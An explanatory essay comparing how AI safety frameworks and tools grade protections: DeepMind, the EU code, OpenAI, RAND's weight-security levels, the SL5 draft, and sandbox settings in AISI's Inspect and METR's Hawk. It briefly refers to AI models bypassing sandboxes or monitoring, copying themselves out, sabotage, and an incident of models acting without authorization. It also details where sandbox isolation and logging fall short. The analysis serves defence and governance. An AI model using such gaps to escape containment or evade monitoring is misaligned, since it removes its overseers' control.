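Google DeepMind sets separate Critical Capability Levels for each risk domain. At these levels, a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer adds protections. In April 2026, the company added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains.

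Security and deployment safeguards follow different procedures. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced recommended security levels for its critical capabilities, to identify where it most needed to prevent theft of the weights. Following RAND's scale, it recommended roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Version 3.1 of its framework adds a stricter "Security Level 2+", which *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, counts among the main improvements. The name suggests that DeepMind wanted an intermediate level between two whole ones.

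Deployment safeguards have no matching scale. According to ConductAtlas, a site that summarises company policies, DeepMind develops safeguards in rounds and then writes a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A corporate governance body must approve the safety case before general release. The outside analysis includes the criticism that the framework still relies on DeepMind's internal judgement, with limited outside accountability.

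This division seems sensible. Encryption and access controls protect model weights in the same way whether the model is good at biology or at hacking, so a scale for weight security can work reasonably well across dangers. Deployment safeguards have to recognise particular kinds of misuse, and success against one kind is weak evidence of success against another. However, the security scale covers only one boundary, the one around the weights.

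### The EU code's security goal

The EU code requires developers to assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. For each risk, the developer defines tiers, usually by capability, and decides what would make the risk acceptable. METR's (2025) template for company frameworks, based mainly on the code, includes a section for estimating when models will reach higher tiers. The tiers form a scale of capability levels, but each developer writes its own, so one company's second cyber tier need not match another's.

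The developer must state a security goal that names the attackers its protections are meant to stop, including insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state. An appendix lists measures for meeting it, such as encrypting stored weights, restricting access to them, checking the backgrounds of staff with access, and having independent reviewers test the defences. It lists sandboxes among the measures against insiders, because a model that tries to copy itself out of the company poses a similar problem to a dishonest employee. A developer can use other measures if they achieve the same objectives.

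The security goal and the list work well together because the goal supplies information that a label such as "ASL-3 security" leaves out, and the list gives an inspector something definite to check. Allowing substitutes makes the list less rigid, but the inspector must then sometimes judge whether a substitute is as good as the listed measure.

The code is less specific about safety measures such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or filtering its answers. Developers often have to adopt at least the state of the art, unless they can conclusively rule out the risk with something less advanced. This requirement becomes stricter as the field improves, without changes to the code, but developers and regulators may disagree about what qualifies. A company also has to translate its own categories into the code's. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in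 May to explain how its practices align with the code and with California's law on frontier AI.

### One model under all three frameworks

Suppose a developer has a model that can find and exploit important security flaws automatically, but gives novices little help with biological weapons.

Under OpenAI's framework, the model is High in cybersecurity and below High in biology. It needs High-standard security, safeguards against cyber misuse before outside release, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. The framework ranks the capability and lists the kinds of safeguard, and the Safety Advisory Group judges whether each safeguard is good enough. If the cyber rating rises to Critical, development must stop until OpenAI has specified what further protections the model needs.

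Under Google DeepMind's framework, the model has reached the critical level for cyber but not for biology. The cyber finding leads to a ranked security level and a safety case about cyberattacks. The governance body accepts or rejects the safety case.

Under the EU code, the model is in a high cyber tier and a low biological tier, on scales the developer wrote. The developer judges whether its safety measures make the cyber risk acceptable. The developer must also meet its security goal, using the measures in the code's appendix or equivalent ones.

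Suppose instead that the model is dangerous in biology and modest at hacking. Under OpenAI's framework, the cyber rating no longer triggers a requirement for misalignment safeguards, and the misuse safeguards have to stop different requests. DeepMind needs a different safety case, but the security level would be the same under its 2025 recommendations. The EU code's list of security measures also stays the same. Across all three frameworks, the two models need similar security for their weights and differ mainly in how the developer controls their use.

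### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits that could rest on a single measure of capability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, wanted AI developers to agree on limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up in capability. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their reasoning that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as the measure.

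Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that its models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1. An agreed limit would have to be very precise, because small differences in perplexity can correspond to large differences in ability.

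The measure is useful because it changes smoothly and developers can calculate it after pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text), before later training makes the model more capable. They could therefore prepare safeguards early. Under Pachocki's proposal, they would not cross the first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 that companies' perplexity scores are not comparable because each company measures them on its own private code. A shared test text could solve that problem, although companies would have to keep it out of their training data. His other objection is harder to address. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index, a difference that arose after pretraining.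 Kaplan argued that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

Kaplan's example shows that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. But Anthropic's index is also a single number, so it alone would not distinguish a model that is good at hacking from one that is good at biology.

Even a perfect measure of general capability would not rank safeguards. If developers agreed on one and each higher threshold only added requirements, the sets of requirements would automatically form a chain, each containing the one below it. But two equally capable models, one dangerous in cybersecurity and the other in biology, would both have to meet requirements covering both dangers.

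Companies' actual protections could still be impossible to rank against each other. Pachocki's first limit, which concerns monitoring, might let one company continue but require another with better weight security to stop.

A safeguard's strength also depends on the capability of the model it is used against. OpenAI's framework warns that a model with High cyber capability that can work for long periods without direction might bypass sandboxes or monitoring, which would make every other risk harder to track. A sandbox rated 3 against an ordinary model might rate only 1 against Astra. A profile therefore has to specify the model or attacker each rating refers to.

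### The minimum standards due in January 2027

Six US companies have promised to put minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by January 31, 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By December 31, each company is also due to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its controls. These voluntary commitments carry out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed in September.

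Little is public about what form the standards will take. 中财网's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026), from a Chinese financial news site, says that the roadmaps will cover cybersecurity and biosecurity among other areas, which suggests some separation by type of danger. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) mentions protections against unintended system access. Neither account describes numbered levels or a common list. In October, Daws's *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (2026) reported that the government might let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards.

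If each company writes its own minimum, the six minimums could easily be incomparable. A body that wanted a common standard could take their join, which would hold every company to the strictest requirement at each boundary. It could also take their greatest common lower profile, which would be easier to agree on because any company that meets its own minimum would already satisfy it.

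## RAND's security levels for weights and for algorithmic insights

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both borrow security levels from RAND, a US research organisation. RAND's original scale covers only the protection of a company's model weights from theft. A single scale should be most likely to work here, because nobody has to weigh theft against escape or misuse.

### How RAND built the scale

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including six government specialists in information security and 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. It used the interviews and published sources to list 38 attack vectors, which are methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights. The methods fall into nine categories and range from guessing passwords to bribing an engineer to seizing a data centre with soldiers. RAND included a method if it found evidence of real use, if several experts vouched for uses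 that had never become public, or if most of the experts who commented thought the method new but likely.

It also sorted attackers into five classes, mainly by the size of the operation they can mount.

| Class | Typical attackers | Largest operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person with limited skill, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
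| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with less money and skill but good access |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups on ordinary operations | 100 people, one year, $10 million, with a state's help |
| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion |

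The experts judged how likely a single operation of each class was to succeed with each method against an average technology company with basic security. RAND turned their opinions into scores from 1 (at most a 20% chance) to 5 (more than 80%). Some experts gave only ranges or comments, so RAND could not calculate an average and had to judge where opinion centred.

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and each should stop the class of attackers with the same number. A defence against an attack method belongs at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for that method. Bribery, for example, scores 1 for the first two classes and 4 for the third, so defences against it start at SL3. Each level also includes all the controls of the levels below it. SL3 needs two independent layers of security, SL4 needs four and SL5 needs eight, in case some fail.

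The table below applies this rule to RAND's scores and counts the methods that each level has to deal with.

| Category of attack | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Stealing or guessing passwords and other credentials | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Undermining the access control system | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
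| Attacks specific to AI | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Physical access | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Supply chain | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Human intelligence, such as bribery | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| All methods | 10 | 15 | 29 | 37 | 38 |

The total number of methods available to attackers almost doubles at SL3, where they can also use bribery, extortion and wiretaps. SL4 adds eight more methods, including armed break-ins, and SL5 adds only a military takeover.

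A weakness of the rule is that it ignores any method with a 20% or lower chance of success. Each score describes a single operation, and there are likely to be more weak attackers than strong ones. If ten class 2 hackers each had an independent 10% chance of success with some method, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, but the rule would leave that method out of SL2. RAND points out that repeated attempts raise the overall chance of success. It also revised the lists with its experts after applying the rule, so the levels may cover some of these cases.

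### The argument from ranked attackers

The best argument for a single scale is based on attackers. Suppose each class of attacker can carry out every attack that the class below it can, and a system is secure against a class if it stops all of that class's attacks. A system that is secure against class 4 must then also be secure against class 3 and the classes below that. Systems can therefore be ranked by the highest class they are secure against, even if the controls that make them secure can't be ranked.

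For example, one company might keep its weights on a network with no outside connection but let 100 employees into the server room. Another might keep them online behind specialised hardware but let in only ten. Neither set of controls includes the other. Still, if both would stop criminal groups and insiders but not an intelligence agency, both companies are secure against class 3 and no higher. A regulator who wants to know whether a foreign state could steal a model may not care which controls each company uses.

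RAND's scores fit the assumption, since no score for any of the 38 methods falls from one class to the next. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because RAND defined each class to include the capacities of all earlier classes.

Real attackers differ in money, expertise, numbers, infrastructure and the access they already have, and RAND says it simplifies these traits "into a single scale". It advises readers to find the class that best fits an attacker and adjust their defences where the attacker differs from it.

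Sometimes the adjustment would be large. RAND mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights secretly, and it warns that security is much harder for companies whose own government is willing to act against them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that soldiers broke into data centres across Myanmar during the 2021 coup. RAND gives even the world's most capable states a score of only 2 for military takeover. An army with modest hacking skills may score higher than that in its own capital, so an attacker's rank depends partly on where the target is.

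AI may also make individual attackers' abilities more uneven. RAND considered a ready supply of unknown software flaws out of reach for classes 1 and 2, but OpenAI's Astra can now find and exploit such flaws largely by itself. An amateur who got around Astra's safeguards might match a much larger group at this method and still have no chance of bribing an engineer. RAND did not include this method among the seven it marked as likely to change very quickly. The five classes would still be nested, since intelligence agencies can use AI too. But a company worried about well-equipped amateurs would have to move up to SL3, which means also paying for defences against bribery and wiretaps.

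Another difficulty for the argument is that nobody can directly observe whether a system is secure against class 4 operations. A company has to point to its controls and test results, and experts disagree about what these prove. RAND's experts largely agreed on the lists for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 controls would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder class 5. The definitions also become weaker at higher levels. RAND defines SL4 as a system that can "likely" stop most class 4 operations, but SL5 only as a system for which someone could plausibly claim the same about class 5.

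### The case against flexible frameworks

RAND wrote its levels when general security frameworks were moving away from using levels. Several frameworks, including the Cybersecurity Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), guide each organisation to define its own requirements. RAND accepts that this helps organisations fit security to their needs, but warns that, without shared reference points, they can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what it takes to stop the same attacker.

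RAND thinks this may be acceptable, or even useful, if a company risks only its own money. But if stolen weights could help someone attack the public, one security team's judgement affects people who had no part in it. RAND also wanted policymakers to be able to discuss security with companies that can't reveal all their precautions. They can discuss the company's level instead. It's also easier for a company to promise SL4 by a certain date than to promise a long list of measures.

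This is a strong argument for having someone outside the company define the attackers and spell out the measures, but it doesn't show that one number is enough. A rule could require a company to protect its weights from class 4 attackers and its customers' data from class 2, and everyone would still mean the same thing by "class 4". Frontier AI companies also have more in common than the users of a general framework, which is why RAND thought it could be specific.

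RAND says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and that an overly prescriptive framework may distract a company from its own security needs. A company that achieves the same result in a slightly different way hasn't necessarily failed to meet a level. But if an inspector has to judge whether the result is the same, the levels lose some of the clarity RAND wanted from them.

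### Insiders and criminals at SL3

Class 3 includes both criminal groups, which have money, skill and tools but start outside the company, and disgruntled researchers, who have much less of all three but may already work with the weights every day. RAND put them together because defending against either takes a comparable investment. The defensive measures overlap only partly, so SL3 contains "the union of measures required to protect against actors in this group".

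A simplified version, using five measures from RAND's SL3 list, shows what the union does. Suppose that protection against insiders needs

- approval from more than one person for access to the weights,
- staff who review sensitive actions, and
- software that lets people use the weights but makes copying difficult,

while protection against criminal groups needs

- the same software, because a criminal may take over an employee's account,
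- very frequent software updates, and
- suppliers whose security is as good as the company's own.

Neither list includes the other. Their union, which is also their join, has five measures, since the software appears in both.

SL3 is therefore a sound level. It includes SL2 and protects against both insiders and criminals. But the scale doesn't show partial progress from SL2 to SL3. A company that added only the measures against insiders would remain at SL2, as would one that added only the measures against criminals. RAND describes insiders as one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2, so the first company may have dealt with one of its biggest risks without moving up a level. Anthropic treated the same two groups separately when it relaxed ASL-3 security in May 2025.

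Class 3 is also a join, because RAND gives it the score of its most capable member for each attack method. It therefore describes a composite attacker with the hackers of a criminal group and the access of an employee. Few real attackers have both, although a group that bribes an employee comes close. RAND estimates that such a group has a 60–80% chance of some success with bribery against a company with basic security.

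Insiders' position on the scale depends on the cost of stopping them. A researcher with no hacking skills can't do everything a class 2 hacker can, though class 3 as a whole can because it also includes the criminals. Cost is a reasonable guide for a company planning its security budget, but threats that cost the same to prevent can have little else in common.

### Gaps between categories of attack

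RAND also says that more protection against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in protection against another. Even if a company spends heavily to stop hackers from running code on its servers, a thief may still walk into the building or recruit an employee. An extra copy of the weights on a poorly protected machine can make all the other precautions useless.

A scale can allow for this by using the level of the weakest category as the overall level, as it does with boundaries. A company that met the SL4 requirements in eight of RAND's nine categories but only SL1 for physical access would then be rated SL1, although better physical security alone would bring it to SL4.

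RAND suggests that companies use its lists to find where they fall short. To do this, they have to check each category separately, which in effect produces a profile. A single number is more useful to someone who only needs to know whether a company has reached a required minimum.

Within a category, one measure can sometimes replace another. The lists for algorithmic insights, discussed below, are based on the view that many measures overlap or partly substitute for one another. RAND's independent layers are similar, since one layer should hold if another fails. A simple list of controls is therefore too strict in some places, because a company may fail it for lacking one measure even if another does the same job.

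RAND generally advises companies to complete one level before they spend heavily on the next. It makes an exception for companies that must climb several levels within a few years, because some higher-level measures take so long that work on them has to begin early. Such a company may be constructing an SL5 building before it has finished the personnel checks for SL3. For several years, its protections would not match any level on the scale.

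### A second scale for algorithmic insights

Algorithmic insights are techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build, such as a new way to train a model. Stolen weights give a thief one working model, while a stolen insight could improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has enough computing power and skilled staff to use it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted RAND's approach to insights with the help of 20 experts. They list 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. They trace 38 to RAND's study and add six that matter mainly because people can communicate an insight. The new ones include reading a colleague's screen, drawing information out of someone in conversation and hiring a former employee for their knowledge. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies, hired testers obtained sensitive information in 91% of attempts just by looking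 around, and about half the attempts took less than 15 minutes.

Weights are much larger than algorithmic insights, so the same protections don't always work for both. RAND's SL4 includes hardware that limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. If the limit were one gigabyte per day, a one-terabyte model would take 1,000 days to get out. A five-kilobyte description of a new training method would take less than half a second, and an employee could also memorize it. Such limits would therefore do almost nothing to protect an insight that can be described so briefly, and RAND's experts disagreed about how well they work even for weights.

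Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore propose a second scale of five levels, based on the same five classes of attacker. The main measure is compartmentalisation, dividing secrets among groups of people so that nobody knows everything. At level 2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. Level 3 adds formal compartments with lists of authorised people, and level 4 separates the compartments with encryption. At level 5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and the company may have to restrict travel and provide living quarters on site.

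Besides costing money, these restrictions hinder research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The experts did not much dispute that strong protection would be both necessary against powerful attackers and very disruptive, but they disagreed about whether it was worth it for a particular company. Those from intelligence backgrounds mostly considered soundproof rooms and shielding essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these were necessary or good value.

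A company can choose different levels for its weights and its insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of an organisation that aims for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights, a profile of (4,2), because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. A company at (3,3) protects its weights less and its insights more, so neither profile includes the other, and their join, the lowest profile that includes both, is (4,3).

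The two scales are still connected, because each insight level includes the measures of the weight level with the same number and adds to them. Insight level 3 therefore includes weight levels 1, 2 and 3. But weight level 4 and insight level 2 are incomparable, because weight level 4 includes special hardware that insight level 2 doesn't require, while insight level 2 includes rules for sharing research that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added for insights.

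This connection leaves far fewer incomparable pairs of profiles. If a company could choose any level from 1 to 5 on each scale, there would be 25 profiles and 300 pairs, of which 100, or one in three, would be incomparable. Since the insight level can't be higher than the weight level, only 15 profiles remain, and 15 of their 105 pairs, or one in seven, are incomparable. A single scale could still include no more than nine of the 15 profiles, because each step from (1,1) to (5,5) raises at least one of the two levels.

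It makes sense to connect the scales because someone who has the weights may be able to work out some of the methods behind them. But the connection doesn't suit a company that publishes its weights and keeps its training methods secret. Such a company might want something like (0,4), which the cumulative lists don't allow. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also say that a company should meet an "appropriate" weight level for its models, which may leave room for an exception.

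Their study keeps the most useful part of RAND's argument, its ranking of attackers, but drops the idea that a company needs a single security level. "Secure against class 4" still has a definite meaning if one specifies what is secure.

### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Standard, a preliminary draft by Thiergart and colleagues dated March 2026, is one detailed attempt to turn RAND's top level into rules. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit of security specialists from AI companies, government and data centres, produced it. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

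The draft is an overlay, a set of additions and changes to NIST's standard catalogue of security controls, so companies that already use the catalogue can see exactly what SL5 would add. For example, one control in the catalogue requires two people to approve certain sensitive actions, which each organisation chooses. Under the overlay, AI companies should focus this control on actions that involve the most sensitive models or their encryption keys. For actions on the weights, one of the two people must hold the highest of the draft's five staff clearances.

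This first version covers only measures that take years to prepare and does not yet include many of the other controls needed for SL5. A company that followed only this draft could have a shielded building and specially designed chips but poor password rules. The complete overlay will build on a US Defense Department baseline for classified systems.

Thiergart and colleagues also define "SL5" more broadly than RAND did. Besides the weights, their draft covers research and software that could help a rival build a similar model, the data that goes into the model, and the answers that come out. It is meant to prevent tampering and loss of service as well as theft. A company could therefore meet RAND's definition of SL5 without meeting the task force's.

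Even within the draft, the rules depend on the threat. For buildings, the draft uses part of ICD 705, the US government's rules for facilities where staff handle intelligence secrets. Which part applies depends on whether the company gives priority to preventing the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also wants protection against sabotage, AI systems that act on their own and the theft of algorithms. The second option adds threats to the first, so the two options can still be ranked. The draft has no separate option for a company that worries about sabotage but not much about theft.

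There is some reason to put protection against theft first. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, counts protecting weights from the most capable attackers among the hardest problems in AI security. It also notes that many of a model's safeguards are part of the weights, so a thief could remove them. But weight security doesn't replace other protections, because it does little against sabotage by a company's own AI.

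The draft also sets different rules for different parts of the company's network. The weights stay in small "Weight Enclaves" that run only tested and signed code, and staff may not write or try out code inside them. Applying these rules everywhere would make research very slow, so experiments that AI models write and run take place in confined environments on a wider network, which is also cut off from the internet but allows new and untested code. The rules for the enclaves are mainly meant to control what gets out.

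Such a network can't serve the public, because nothing outside can connect to it. RAND's SL5 made an exception to complete isolation for models in production. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company close to automating AI research, which they expect to gain more from using its best models internally than from selling access to them. If they are wrong, a company will give up much more by adopting SL5.

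The draft still uses scales where the thing being measured is simple. Its five staff clearances, for example, depend on how close a person gets to the most sensitive models and systems. Checks become stricter at each higher clearance, and the time between them falls from 18 months at the lowest to 13 at the highest. Only people with the highest clearance may enter the protected areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be there at all times.

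Government facilities that follow ICD 705 need official accreditation, but under the draft a company's own security chief or site security manager can certify its buildings. Thiergart and colleagues list it as an open question whether this would give meaningful assurance. They also doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough to keep out a determined state, and say governments may have to help.

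## Sandboxes and remote execution in AI agent testing

RAND's levels cover protecting a company's secrets from theft. An organisation that tests AI agents must also stop them from doing damage outside the test. The organisation can choose different protections for each test, usually in a short settings file, and these files show in detail which protections are used together and which aren't.

### Where the work happens

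Suppose a tester asks an agent to find the largest file in a folder. The model, which runs on its provider's machines, outputs a shell command. The testing program executes the command in the sandbox and returns the output to the model, which then generates its next response.

Some of the agent's requests never reach the sandbox. AISI's *Sandboxing* explains that in Inspect, the institute's testing software, a tool's own code runs as part of the testing program, and only the work that the tool sends to the sandbox runs there. The shell tool sends its commands to the sandbox, but a tool that a tester wrote to look up the weather might not, and it would then use the testing program's internet connection. AISI warns that cutting off the sandbox's network restricts neither that connection nor provider-run tools.

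METR built its testing platform, Hawk, on top of Inspect. METR treats the testing program as trusted and leaves its internet access open, because the program has to contact the model and install software. It treats the sandbox as untrusted. The sandbox starts without internet access and contains no key for using the model, so the agent's commands can't call the model directly.

### AISI's three axes

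AISI published a protocol with its sandboxing toolkit in August 2025 to help testers decide how much isolation a test needs. The protocol has three axes: tooling (the tools the model gets, including whether it can run code), host and network.

*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) labels its threat model "T0.H2.N2", with separate grades for tooling, host and network but none for overall safety. This threat model covers an operator who runs untrusted code, such as Python written by an AI, on infrastructure the operator trusts. AISI expects a technical lead and the senior person responsible for the test to decide case by case what is appropriate.

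Tests differ in what they require on each axis. A model that only answers written questions about biology needs no tools, so it can't run commands that could threaten the host. A test of online research needs the network but may not need to run code. A test of hacking skill on a simulated company network needs code, a well-protected host and, usually, no route to the real internet. Testers sometimes open the network on purpose. AISI did so in the test that led to its July 2026 incident, according to Paubox's *AI safety institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization*.

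Three axes may still be too few, because two products can each be ahead on a different reasonable measure of the same boundary. Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared five sandbox products on six properties that bear mainly on the host axis. One product, Arrakis, runs each sandbox in a small virtual machine. Another, gVisor, puts a substitute kernel between the sandbox and the host's own kernel. (The kernel is the core of an operating system, and code that takes it over controls the whole machine.) In two standard workloads, Arrakis made only 5 and 8 kinds of request to the host's kernel, while gVisor made 33 and 41. But of 14 kernel features associated with known types of attack, 12 were reachable under Arrakis and only 5 under gVisor. These figures describe the products' default settings, and a reachable feature isn't necessarily exploitable.

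Andronchik and Lokhmakov do not combine their results into one ranking, because operators care about different properties. They also found that the age of the software could matter more to an operator than its design. Developers of the underlying isolation software typically had a fix ready the day they disclosed a flaw, but products built on it took from zero to more than 471 days to adopt new versions. Two sandboxes of the same type can therefore offer quite different protection.

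### Standard and strict

METR gives Hawk's users two named levels. At the standard level, the sandbox is usually an ordinary container, which shares its host machine's kernel with other sandboxes. Each task's author decides what the sandbox can reach.

Under Strict, Hawk removes nearly all the container's special privileges. It also runs the sandbox on a hardened runtime, software that keeps the agent's commands off the shared kernel. Depending on the installation, the runtime is either gVisor or a Nitro Sandbox, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Finally, the person who launches a batch of tests decides what the sandboxes can reach, and the author of a task can't add to that.

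With all other settings at their defaults, strict has every protection that standard has and adds more, so the two names form a consistent scale. Both start without internet access. But a real configuration can also list allowed internet domains, name a runtime, allow a graphics processor (GPU) and permit tools that run on a provider's machines. Once configurations differ in these options, strict no longer always includes standard's protections.

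Allowed domains are the simplest example. One setting gives a strict sandbox access to the whole internet, while a standard sandbox has no internet access unless its task specifies it. The strict sandbox is better isolated from the host machine, but with this setting it can reach far more of the internet.

Hawk lets a single task have a higher level than the rest of its batch, but not a lower one. A task can still be less protected than its batch. METR's own example puts a task with full internet access in a batch with none, which Hawk permits because both are at the "strict" level. A task's isolation settings also replace most of the batch's settings instead of adding to them. If a tester requires every program in the batch to run without administrator rights and then writes separate settings for one task, that task loses the requirement unless the tester repeats it.

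Network access also affects monitoring. When a tester names particular sites, METR normally sends the traffic through a proxy that logs requests. A gVisor sandbox with access to the whole internet has no such proxy, and so no request log. On some installations, a tester can record every connection by explicitly choosing a Nitro Sandbox. Two strict tests with the same unlimited internet access can therefore leave very different records.

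Monitoring adds its own delay. METR also offers Kata, another runtime that gives each sandbox a virtual machine. On Kata's two more restrictive networks, every program has to wait until the system has recorded its start. In one of METR's measurements, a simple loop started about 35 programs a second under this rule and about 410 on Kata's open network, where the virtual machine is the same but programs don't wait.

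The level can even be misleading, because an agent that can't run any commands may get the lower label. A test in which the model only answers questions needs no sandbox. If the tester specifies "strict" for it, Hawk won't start, because there is no sandbox to apply the controls to. METR advises adding a sandbox or running the test at the lower level, "standard".

### A GPU or a separate kernel

Some tests need a GPU, such as those where the agent has to train a small model. None of Hawk's hardened runtimes can give a sandbox access to a GPU, so a strict test that requires one fails to start unless the tester makes an exception. Under the exception, the part of the sandbox that uses the GPU runs as an ordinary container on the machine's own kernel but keeps the other strict protections. The rest of the sandbox keeps its hardened runtime.

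In some other tests, METR asks people to attempt the same tasks as the AI. These people need to log in to the sandbox remotely, which the strict setting prevents. For these tests, METR suggests the standard setting with a hardened runtime, which adds "the kernel boundary alone".

The table compares the two arrangements, using gVisor as the hardened runtime in the second.

| | Strict, with a GPU allowed | Standard, with gVisor |
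|---|---|---|
| Separate kernel | No, for the part that uses the GPU | Yes |
| Container privileges | Hawk removes nearly all of them | The task keeps its own |
| Who decides what the sandbox can reach | The person who launches the tests | The task's author |
| A task asks for internet access that the launcher hasn't allowed | Hawk refuses to start | The task gets access |
| A task needs a GPU | The task can use one | Hawk refuses to start |
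| Provider-run web search | Hawk can block it | Hawk doesn't block it |

The first arrangement gives the launcher control of the network but has no separate kernel, and the second does the reverse. Which one is safer depends on the test. If other tests on the same machine hold valuable data, the missing kernel boundary is the bigger worry. If nobody has checked the task author's network settings, it may be better to have the launcher control the network.

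The join of the two is (1,1), which is ordinary strict. In Hawk, a tester can request this setting but can't have it together with a GPU. Not all sandboxes have this limitation. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* can run GPU work under gVisor. It still protects against flaws in the Linux kernel, but not against every flaw in the NVIDIA driver, the software that controls the GPU. The profile would need a rating between 0 and 1 to describe this partial protection.

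For GPU tasks that also run untrusted code, METR recommends compensating in other ways, such as cutting off the internet, monitoring more closely, having a person approve the agent's actions, or using dedicated machines. More of one protection can make up for less of another, but this doesn't show that they belong on a single scale, because they protect in different ways. If a test has a machine to itself, an agent that takes over the kernel has no neighbouring tests to interfere with. Cutting off the internet doesn't protect neighbouring tests, but it limits what the agent can do to everyone else. A person who approves commands can stop a harmful one before it runs, provided they recognise it. Any of these might be enough for a particular test, but a tester has to know what could go wrong before choosing one, and a fixed rule for substituting one protection for another would skip that step.

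### Tools on a provider's machines

The sandbox's network rules don't govern tools that the provider runs, so the tester controls them mainly by limiting which requests reach the provider. METR sends model requests through a gateway called Middleman. The operator of a Hawk installation can set Middleman to reject requests to search the web, fetch web pages, give the provider's code service network access, or use an image or file by its web address or file ID. With this setting, Middleman also rejects any type of content it doesn't recognise, but it still accepts images and files that the tester includes directly in the request.

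The restriction applies more to network access than to remote execution, so a provider can still run the agent's code on its own machines as long as that code can't use the network. The error message leaves out the name of the setting that would lift the restriction, because the model under test may read the message.

This restriction applies only if the operator has enabled it, the whole batch is strict, and the batch uses restricted credentials, so the "strict" label alone does not show that it is on. A batch that runs on a user's ordinary credentials does not have this restriction at either level. All tasks in a batch share one access token, so a strict task in a standard batch does not have it either, and a tester who permits provider-run search for one task permits it for the entire batch. Tasks that need different rules have to run in separate batches.

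When a provider runs the search, the sandbox's proxy log doesn't show the pages that the provider visits. Provider-run search is also hard to place on AISI's axes, because turning it off is a decision about tools but mainly affects what the model can reach. Someone who saw only a strict network grade might wrongly conclude that the model had no access to the live web, so readers need to consider the tooling and network grades together.

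A rule that an agent "may use a shell" doesn't settle which organisation is responsible for the sandbox. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares four model providers and finds that Anthropic supplies only the definitions of its Bash and text-editor tools, leaving the customer to run and isolate the commands. OpenAI offers a ready-made isolated environment with a file system, a shell and installed software.

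### Why two levels are still useful

Most testers don't want to compare kernels before every test. They can usually get several protections by writing one word, "strict", and METR says that most tasks run unchanged at that setting. An operator can also make "strict" the default, so that people who never think about isolation still get it.

The best feature of strict is that Hawk reports the problem instead of starting the tests if the installation has no hardened runtime, or if a task requests network access that the launcher hasn't allowed. METR promises that strict "never quietly runs without one of its controls", so it's safe to try it on a task that may not support it.

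Separate settings are easier to get wrong, and a long list of independent requirements creates more opportunities for mistakes. For example, if a tester doesn't supply a configuration file for a Docker container, AISI's Inspect writes one that turns off the container's network. If the tester does supply a file, perhaps only to give the container more memory, it completely replaces the automatic one. Docker allows outgoing internet access by default, so the tester has to remember to turn the network off again.

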